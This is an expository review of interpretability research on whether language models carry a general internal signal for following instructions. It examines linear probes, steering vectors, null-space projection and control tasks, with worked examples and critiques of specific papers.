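A model might represent each task separately, or it might also have a general signal for whether a response does what the user asked. Such a signal would be present whether the user had asked for and received a sentence of exactly ten words or a positive film review. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (*Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, 2025) found a direction in models' activations that predicts whether a model will follow instructions. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (*Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, 2025) made models follow instructions more often by adding vectors to their activations. Rocchetti and Ferrara (*How LLMs Follow Instructions*, 2026) cite both papers as evidence for a dimension dedicated to instruction following, but argue that no general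 mechanism exists.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Heo and colleagues also doubt that one direction covers every kind of instruction, and Stolfo and colleagues computed a separate vector for each kind. A model also doesn't need a general compliance signal to have task concepts, since it could represent "opposite" and "shorter" well without one.

### Predicting compliance from activations

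A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to fit labelled examples, while the language model stays the same. If w = (2, −1) and b = 0, the activation (1.5, 1) gives a total of 2 and a probability of 0.88, while (0, 2) gives −2 and 0.12. The weights also define a direction, and moving an activation along it raises the predicted probability of success.

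An accurate probe shows only that the activations contain information that helps predict success. That information may be about something else that correlates with success.

Heo and colleagues used five types of instruction: include certain keywords, avoid certain keywords, use a word a minimum number of times, include placeholders, and end with a given phrase. They combined each type with the same 100 tasks, such as writing a résumé, and checked the responses with a program. Their probes used the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

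The probes' AUROC is the probability that they score a random case where the model followed the instruction higher than a random case where it didn't. On tasks left out of training, it ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 across four models. Probes trained on four types of instruction and tested on the fifth scored between 0.50 and 0.56, close to chance. Using 23 types instead of five didn't help.

Even the probe's good scores on new tasks may come just from recognising the type of instruction, since success rates vary widely by type. Llama-2-13B included required keywords 87% of the time, but it avoided forbidden ones only 28% of the time and ended with the required phrase 17% of the time. The published success rates are enough to calculate how well a probe would do by recognising instruction type alone.

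| Model | Probe, new tasks | Instruction type alone (calculated) | Probe, new instruction types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

In every model, predicting success from the type alone would have worked slightly better than using the probe. This assumes that the researchers scored all five types together, as their description suggests. If they did, the probe may have learned nothing about whether a particular response would succeed. That would also explain why it failed on new types, since differences between types can't help when the test covers only one. Scoring the new tasks separately for each type would show whether the probe had learned more than those differences.

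*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) shows the value of a baseline like this. It used probes to predict which ingredients a model would leave out of a dish. Guessing the usual answer for each ingredient was right 77.4% of the time. The best probe reached 83.8%, only 6.4 points higher, so the activations contained some information about the coming answer, but much less than the probe's accuracy alone would suggest. Asking the model which ingredients it would use was more accurate than either, at 87.8%.

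Heo and colleagues also added their direction to the activations. This raised the success rate by 2 to 6 percentage points, while adding random directions lowered it by 2 to 8. They had fitted the direction to the same prompts they tested it on, but using separate prompts gave only slightly smaller gains. This result is their best evidence that the direction captures more than the type of instruction. It remains unclear what the direction does capture, since in two models, rewording a prompt moved the activation along it more than making the instruction easier did.

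### A separate vector for each instruction

Stolfo and colleagues gave a model the same request with and without an instruction, such as to answer in JSON, and compared the activations at the last token. With N pairs of prompts, the steering direction is the average difference, scaled to a length of 1:

v = (1/N) · Σ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ), u = v / ‖v‖,

where xᵢ⁺ is the activation with the instruction and xᵢ the one without it. For format instructions, they then moved each new activation along u until it reached the average level for prompts that contain the instruction. If u is (1, 0) and that average is 5, the activation (2, 7) becomes (5, 7).

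When the prompt contained no format instruction, the models met the format requirement by accident about 10% of the time, and steering raised this to about 30%. When the prompt contained the instruction, steering clearly helped only two of the four models.

The vectors seem to represent the requested content or format, not obedience. The researchers identified the tokens each vector favoured most. The vector for answering in Urdu favoured "Islam" and "Pakistan", and the one for JSON favoured curly brackets. The clearest case is the vector for avoiding a word, which made the forbidden word more likely. A general compliance signal should have made it less likely. To suppress the word, the researchers instead computed a vector for including it and subtracted that vector.

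Vectors from the tuned Gemma 2 models also steered the corresponding base models. In the 2-billion-parameter base model, they worked better than the model's own vectors. This fits Davidson and colleagues' finding that instruction vectors taken from tuned models work in some base models.

### One general probe against nine specialists

Rocchetti and Ferrara tested directly for a shared signal. They collected responses from four language models and from existing texts, and paired them with prompts for nine tasks. Half of the pairs were successes. They generally made failures by pairing a prompt with a good response to a different version of the request, such as a 20-word sentence for a prompt that asked for five words. They then ran the pairs through three instruction-tuned models and tested whether probes could distinguish successes from failures.

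A specialist probe trained on one task, and a general probe trained on all nine. The table gives their average accuracies.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of characters | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Avoiding a word | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| JSON format | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Formal or informal style | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Number of words | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
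| Including a word | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Toxic or non-toxic comment | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Positive or negative review | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| News topic | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| General probe | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

Averaged over every layer and position, the general probe beats the topic specialist in all three models and the sentiment specialist in Llama, although Rocchetti and Ferrara write that it consistently does worse than the specialists. Its average is only 4 points below the mean of the nine specialists in Llama, 7 in Gemma and 8 in Qwen. These averages include positions where no probe could succeed, which makes all the differences look smaller. At its best layers, the general probe falls short of the specialists' highest scores.

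Such a gap would be likely even if a shared signal existed. A specialist probe can use the shared signal along with any clues specific to its task, while the general probe needs one set of weights that works for every task. The general probe could also do well without a shared signal, by learning several unrelated rules. Training on eight tasks and testing on the ninth, much as Heo and colleagues did with types of instruction, would be more informative.

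Rocchetti and Ferrara tested each specialist probe on the tasks it wasn't trained on. They describe the transfer as weak and limited to groups of related tasks, but some of it was strong. Llama's topic probe scored between 0.78 and 0.87 on sentiment and on avoiding a word. Avoiding a word has little obvious connection with news topics, so this result is compatible with a partly shared signal.

### Compliance or a mismatch in the text

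The models in this study did not write the responses during the test, so the probes measured how a model represents a finished text that does or doesn't fit the prompt. Before the response began, the probes were at chance. They had to be, whether or not models plan, because an activation can't depend on later tokens and each prompt was about equally likely to precede a good or a bad response. Rocchetti and Ferrara therefore can't infer from this result, as they do in one of the paper's main conclusions, that models monitor compliance while writing instead of planning it.

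Some probes may also have succeeded without any representation of compliance. Four specialist probes (character count, word count, JSON and avoiding a word) were more than 90% accurate within the first few layers, where the model has done little processing. For character counts, a probe could combine the requested number, which is in the prompt, with the token's position, which roughly indicates the length of the response so far. For JSON, the published check tests only whether the response is valid JSON, so a probe could ignore the prompt.

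The sentiment task is harder to solve this way. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 if the prompt asks for a positive review and −1 if it asks for a negative one, and the second number describes the actual review the same way. Successes are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and failures are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear probe can't do the task reliably unless the model has already combined the two numbers. A probe with a hidden layer can combine them itself. The averages in the table include both kinds of probe.

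A linear probe that seems to detect compliance might only detect whether the text is surprising. After a request for a positive review, the model gives the words of a hostile one a low probability, as it would after any misleading introduction. To separate surprise from compliance, researchers could replace the instruction with a statement such as "Here is a positive review" and check whether the same probe still distinguishes reviews that match the introduction from reviews that don't.

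### Removing one task's information

Rocchetti and Ferrara's third test asks whether the probe for one task depends on information about another. They used iterative null-space projection, which *Null It Out* (2020) describes as a way to remove a property from a set of activations. First, researchers train a linear probe for the property and scale its weights to a vector u of length 1. Then they subtract the part of each activation that lies along u:

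h′ = h − (u·h) u.

If u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 5), then u·h is 7 and h′ is (0.8, −0.6). The probe now gets the same total from every activation, so it can't distinguish them. Other directions often carry part of the same information, so the researchers train a new probe on what is left, remove its direction, and repeat. Rocchetti and Ferrara stopped when accuracy fell below 0.55.

They then tested another task's probe on the altered activations and calculated

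normalised drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 0.5).

A drop of 0 means no effect, and a drop of 1 means the probe does no better than chance. The following numbers are invented to show how the measure behaves.

| Probe | Information removed | Before | After | Normalised drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Topic | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Sentiment | Word count | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
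| Topic | Sentiment | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The first and third rows have the same normalised drop, although the topic probe lost only 5 points. With a weak probe, a small random change can look like strong dependence.

Removing the information used by one probe usually had little effect on the others, and the dependences between probes were often one-way. In Llama, the topic probe depended on information about sentiment and about avoiding a word. Removing the general probe's information barely affected most specialist probes. This is stronger evidence against a shared signal than the average accuracies are, because specialists that relied on the general probe's signal should have become less accurate.

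But a specialist that uses an easy clue, such as the length of the text, would be unaffected even if the model also had a general signal. The directions for different tasks could also come from different layers, where the same information may have a different form. Rocchetti and Ferrara acknowledge that this may add noise. Removing 50 directions is also likely to do more damage than removing five. Removing equal numbers of random directions would show how much of each drop is due to the number removed.

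The test that Rocchetti and Ferrara call causal measures a change in a probe's accuracy, not in the model's behaviour. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes how to test behaviour by removing the information, letting the model continue from the altered activations and checking whether its output changes. That study found that models did not necessarily use the properties that probes could detect accurately when making predictions. Here, researchers could remove the word-count information and then count the words in the sentences the model writes.

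*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) compares probe results with behaviour in models that control robots. The robots succeeded more often on instructions whose target object the probes identified more accurately, though this is only a correlation across 36 instructions.

### Controls with random labels

A powerful probe can learn a task by itself, even if the activations don't represent the relevant property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Suppose a probe has to identify parts of speech. In the control task, each word gets one of the same labels at random and keeps it everywhere, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so the probe can learn them only by memorising words. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

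selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on a control task with meaningless labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The second probe's high accuracy on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because it could learn the meaningless labels almost as well.

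Selectivity depends on the choice of control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random labels don't resemble natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but it has only one label in the control task. The control may therefore measure how well a probe memorises words, but not how well it could learn a more realistic pattern.

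A control task for compliance could keep the prompts and responses but redefine success arbitrarily. With the four news topics, a business report might count as fulfilling a request for sports, and a technology report as fulfilling a request for business. If a probe learned these false pairings as easily as the real ones, its accuracy would show that the activations contain the requested and actual topics, but not that the model represents whether they match. Rocchetti and Ferrara report no such control.

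### Controls with random directions

Steering experiments need a different control, because a large change to an activation in any direction can alter the output. *SteerCheck* (2026) examines which comparisons researchers need before they can attribute an effect to the concept a direction is supposed to represent. The most basic comparison is to add a random vector of the same length as the steering vector.

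Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, used this control with Llama 3.1 8B. In each prompt, the system message, where developers set general rules, conflicted with the user's instruction. In one prompt about the capital of China, the system message limited the answer to fewer than 5 words and the user asked for at least 30. Zeng tried to make the model follow the system message by adding a vector computed from other conflicts. At high strengths, this vector shortened the answers, but so did a random one. Zeng concludes that even random steering increases instruction following when it is strong enough.

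The evidence for this is thin. It comes from a few prompts, and the random vector had no effect when the two instructions changed places. Heo and colleagues found the opposite with about 500 prompts per model, though they changed a different layer and used other strengths. Some of Zeng's steered answers were also shorter because the text was becoming incoherent. At the highest strength shown, the answer was "I is a fascinating city known at the West." In another case, the user asked for the word "like" at least ten times, and the steered model repeated it 339 times in a string of nonsense, which a program that only counts words would record as compliance.

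A direction also depends on the wording of the prompts used to compute it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Like Stolfo and colleagues' vectors, these are differences between average activations. Two directions computed with the same wording but different test items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction). With different wordings, the similarity fell to 0.37. Noël also found that a direction with no information about testing reproduced much of the published scores, because the two groups of prompts differed in their surface form.

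Noël's results concern another concept, but directions for compliance could have the same problem. Stolfo and colleagues varied the phrasing of their instructions, which should reduce the problem. As with Bigoulaeva and colleagues' probes, a stricter test would compute the direction from one set of phrasings and test it on very different ones.
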